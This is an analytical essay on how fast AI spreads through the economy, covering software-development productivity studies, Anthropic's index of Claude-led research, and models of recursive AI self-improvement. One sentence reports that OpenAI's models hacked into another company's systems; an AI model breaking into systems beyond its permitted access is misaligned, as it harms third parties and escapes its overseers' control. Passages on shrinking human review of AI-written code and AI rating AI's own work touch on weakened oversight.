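*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes three main disagreements behind forecasts of AGI. One of them, the "diffusion crux", is about how quickly AGI would transform the economy if someone built it.

People who expect rapid diffusion think that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use. They also expect competition between firms and between countries to push everyone to adopt these systems. People who expect slow diffusion point to regulation, legal liability, public opposition, and the need for factories and robots to do physical work. They also argue that the number of chatbot sign-ups is a poor measure of how deeply an economy uses the technology.

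Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of the RAND report, while people directed, checked and revised the text. The report describes the two positions fairly, but at least one detail elsewhere is misleading. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues write that the later forecast also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both cases. The 69-year gap therefore probably reflects the wording of the questions, not the time researchers expect diffusion to take.

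The evidence that Sarma and colleagues review dates from 2023 to 2025, and each side can explain most of it. In one experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities but did substantially worse on a task outside them. Patel could say that the model lacked a necessary ability. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that firms need time to find out where a model's abilities end. The lack of large effects on the whole economy could mean that diffusion is slow, or that firms are in the early part of a productivity J-curve. And if future systems can remove the obstacles to their own use, data on current systems, which can't, will not show how fast the future ones would spread.

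Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that evidence will settle the question bit by bit. They think settling it may require either observing far more capable systems as they face real barriers, or a theory of how much ability would be enough to overcome those barriers.

This may be too pessimistic, because firms could test part of the question now. A firm could give an AI system the same instructions, access and supervisor as a new employee, record how long the system takes to work without extra help, and repeat the trial with each new generation of models. If the time fell to a few weeks and firms then began to use the systems widely, that would support Patel. If the time fell that far but firms still took years to put the systems to work, Narayanan and Kapoor would have much better evidence than they have today.

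## AI in software development and AI research

If AI can speed up its own diffusion, it is most likely to do so in software development and AI research. A manufacturer needed a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors, but a software company already has the computers and internet connection that AI needs. It can also release most programs without anyone's permission. The main things it lacks are code and know-how, and language models can help produce both. Programmers also record almost every change they make, so economists can follow a gain from the first lines of code to the finished product.

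AI has greatly increased the amount of code that programmers write, but the number of products they release has risen much less, and people don't seem to use more software. AI companies also delegate a large and growing share of their research to their models, but the best available estimate suggests that the resulting progress is not yet self-sustaining.

### A company that tried to double its output

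Programmers who work together usually submit their changes in bundles called pull requests, which a colleague can check before someone merges them into the main program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and gave them a year to do it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of this increase could have had other causes, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by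 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 to 18%, neither of them statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

In one study, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising for months. Surveys of workers in general show no such pattern in the time they save per hour of AI-assisted work. Programmers may have learned to use the tools better, but the models also improved during those months, and the study could not measure how much each new model contributed.

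The company took ten months to reach its target, while large firms in the late 1980s and early 1990s took at least five to seven years to get the full benefit of their computers. This comparison is too favourable to AI, because a pull request is only a step towards a product. The company was also unusually well prepared, since it was already keen on AI and let its engineers use the tools without limit. Its monthly spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

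Other measurements of AI's effect on programming vary widely. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a search of more than 30 million code changes by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. When METR (2026) ran a new experiment, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers probably gain most from it, so their absence makes the estimated benefit too low. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did a year earlier, but considers its new data too unreliable to say how much.

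### Old code and the case of Bun

Adopting AI raised the output of the company's engineers by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimated gain was 12%, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Old software may be slowing the adoption of AI much as old factories slowed the adoption of earlier technologies, though the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference.

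Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, shows that AI can sometimes replace old code quickly. Jarred Sumner began writing it in the language Zig in 2021, and in 2026 he used Claude to rewrite it in Rust. He wanted fewer crashes, and partly blamed the existing ones on Bun's mix of automatic and manual memory management. He had promised an account of the rewrite since 9 May and published it, as *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), on 8 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarks that the wait for the post was significantly longer than the rewrite, so the rewrite took well under two months.

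Sumner has a conflict of interest. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was also an early user of the rewrite, in its coding tool Claude Code. Sumner writes that Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison found a version of Bun newer than any public release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the rewrite was in use.

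This is good evidence that AI can make some software migrations much cheaper. In the computer era, the cost of rewriting programs kept many companies on IBM's mainframes. But Sumner had known his program from the start, and he tested and reviewed the rewrite in fairly sophisticated ways. A bank with thirty-year-old software may no longer employ anyone who understands it, and its customers would notice a mistake in their balances.

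### From code to products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far the gains extend beyond writing code. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: one that completes code as the developer types, one that works alongside the developer, and the most independent kind, which completes a task on its own and returns the finished code.

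| Measure of output | Level with all three kinds of tool (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The largest drop, from lines of code to the next measure, may mean little. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work because an AI tool can easily write fifty lines where a person would have written ten. The drop from pull requests to releases is more important. Developers submitted 150% more pull requests but issued only 30% more releases. Between a pull request and a release, people have to check the changes, decide whether they belong in the product and prepare it for users.

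Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to these human stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means not at all easily. Suppose, with invented weights, that releases depend equally on code and on the human effort of reviewing and launching it. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

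releases = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code raises releases by 21%, and increasing it a hundredfold raises them by 26%. Doubling both would double releases. Once AI has made code plentiful, producing more of it therefore adds almost nothing to releases unless something also speeds up the later stages.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has had the same experience, with human code review becoming the constraint on its work.

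AI can do some of the reviewing too. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments and more often simply approved the change. The pattern is similar in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

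Lighter review does not seem to have done obvious damage so far, since the share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat. But this measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, which can take years to show up. A firm that cuts back on review may have removed a bottleneck, or it may only have delayed the discovery of these problems.

Once released, products must also find users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. People also have limited time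 to use apps, however quickly they are written.

This is discouraging, but app stores are a narrow measure of software's value. They leave out programs that companies write for their own use, and a better version of an existing product may not show up as a new app. Human review and launch decisions best explain the gap between code and releases. The gap between releases and use depends more on customers, and AI that writes code faster does little to close it.

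### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies have an advantage over most other adopters because they both make the technology and use it. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, much of the delay arises because makers and users decide separately. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for customers to redesign their work around Claude, and its researchers can ask the colleagues who develop Claude to fix what it does badly.

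Anthropic has published an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the index runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. Claude "leads" a task at level 4, meaning it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at level 5.

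These figures come entirely from Anthropic, and Claude did much of the measuring. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company listed about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk.

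Even if the ratings are right, the index does not measure how much faster research has become, because a person may need hours to check something that Claude produced in minutes. The index can also jump after a small change in ability. If a slightly better model needs one instruction for a job that used to need three, many similar tasks could move from level 3 to level 4 together. The figures are better evidence of diffusion inside one company, which seems to have reorganised a quarter of this work in six months.

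Staff surveys are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic's employees have estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive, but they may be enthusiastic about their own product. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on AI risk and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing. METR also criticised the report for leaving out the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it.

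An outside test had more modest results. Programmers compete to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to improve on a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000, and that they made only small contributions. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and most of that time goes into ideas that fail.

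The NanoGPT contest is a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot may clear those branches very quickly and then contribute little. A taller robot would reach more fruit, so an early burst of progress would not show how much progress later models could make.

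### Does the improvement sustain itself?

A new method of inventing can speed up research in many fields. AI can also speed up research on AI itself, which creates a feedback loop. Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* presents an early formal model of this loop. In the model, AI takes over some research tasks, so researchers improve chips and algorithms sooner. The better AI then takes over more tasks, and research speeds up again.

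Davidson's model is much less informative about how long organisations take to adopt AI. He counts a task as readily automatable if automating it with AI would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. His main measure of speed is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A bank that needed seven years to reorganise would not change that measure. The model can therefore help estimate how quickly AI's abilities might grow, but it largely assumes away the delay that slowed the spread of electricity and computers.

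Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is now strong enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They measured algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. In their main version, more efficient algorithms lead to more capable models, which add to the research effort and so lead to still better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

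(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and got about 6.5. The middle term would therefore have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to add more than about 15% to research effort.

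Suppose researchers double algorithmic efficiency. On these figures, the next model scores about 4.5 points higher. Researchers have needed roughly twice the effort to double efficiency, so the loop keeps going only if those 4.5 points double the research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises by at most about 9% for each point a model gains in score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If engineers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees say, each point multiplies productivity by the sixteenth root of 4, or about 1.09. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a little less than half, the next improvement would be smaller,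 and the acceleration would fade.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, and engineers' work is only part of what research needs, so the true figure may be well below 9%. But the effect may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In a METR note (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate is useful mainly because it shows what AI companies would have to measure.

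The loop could also weaken as it runs. Researchers test ideas by training experimental models, and about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to the final versions of its models. If AI proposed ten times as many ideas, the company would still need chips to test them. Some improvements are also limited. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

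Institutions can interrupt even this kind of research. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

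### Faster improvement and faster use

Faster AI research would mainly shorten the wait for a mature technology, which was the chief cause of steam's delay before 1830. Faster adoption depends more on the other causes of delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need ten years to develop a reliable AI system for hospitals, and that hospitals then need seven years to reorganise around it. If AI halves only the research time, the total falls from 17 years to 12. If it halves only the time hospitals need, the total falls to 13.5 years. If it halves both, the total falls to 8.5 years.

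AI can help hospitals with their part even if the research loop never sustains itself. Sumner's rewrite of Bun needed a model good enough to translate a large program, and a hospital could use similar help to replace its old records software. In the two-firm example, cutting the user's cost of invention was enough to end the stagnation. But the evidence from programming suggests that other steps would soon take longer than writing the software.

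Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI improves most easily at work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. It could get much better at this without getting much better at running a hospital ward. In that case AI research would accelerate with little effect on most of the economy. But a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn on the job, which would make AI more useful almost everywhere.

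Most firms have not yet seen gains as rapid as the improvement in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Models improved enormously in that period, so better models alone were evidently not enough to change either at most firms. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

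Slow adoption could eventually slow research too. AI companies need computing power to train models and run experiments, and revenue from customers helps pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop, in which wider adoption pays for better AI, to work more slowly than the research loop. For now, investors provide much of the money because they expect large profits later. Research can therefore advance faster than adoption for some years, but only while investors are willing to wait.
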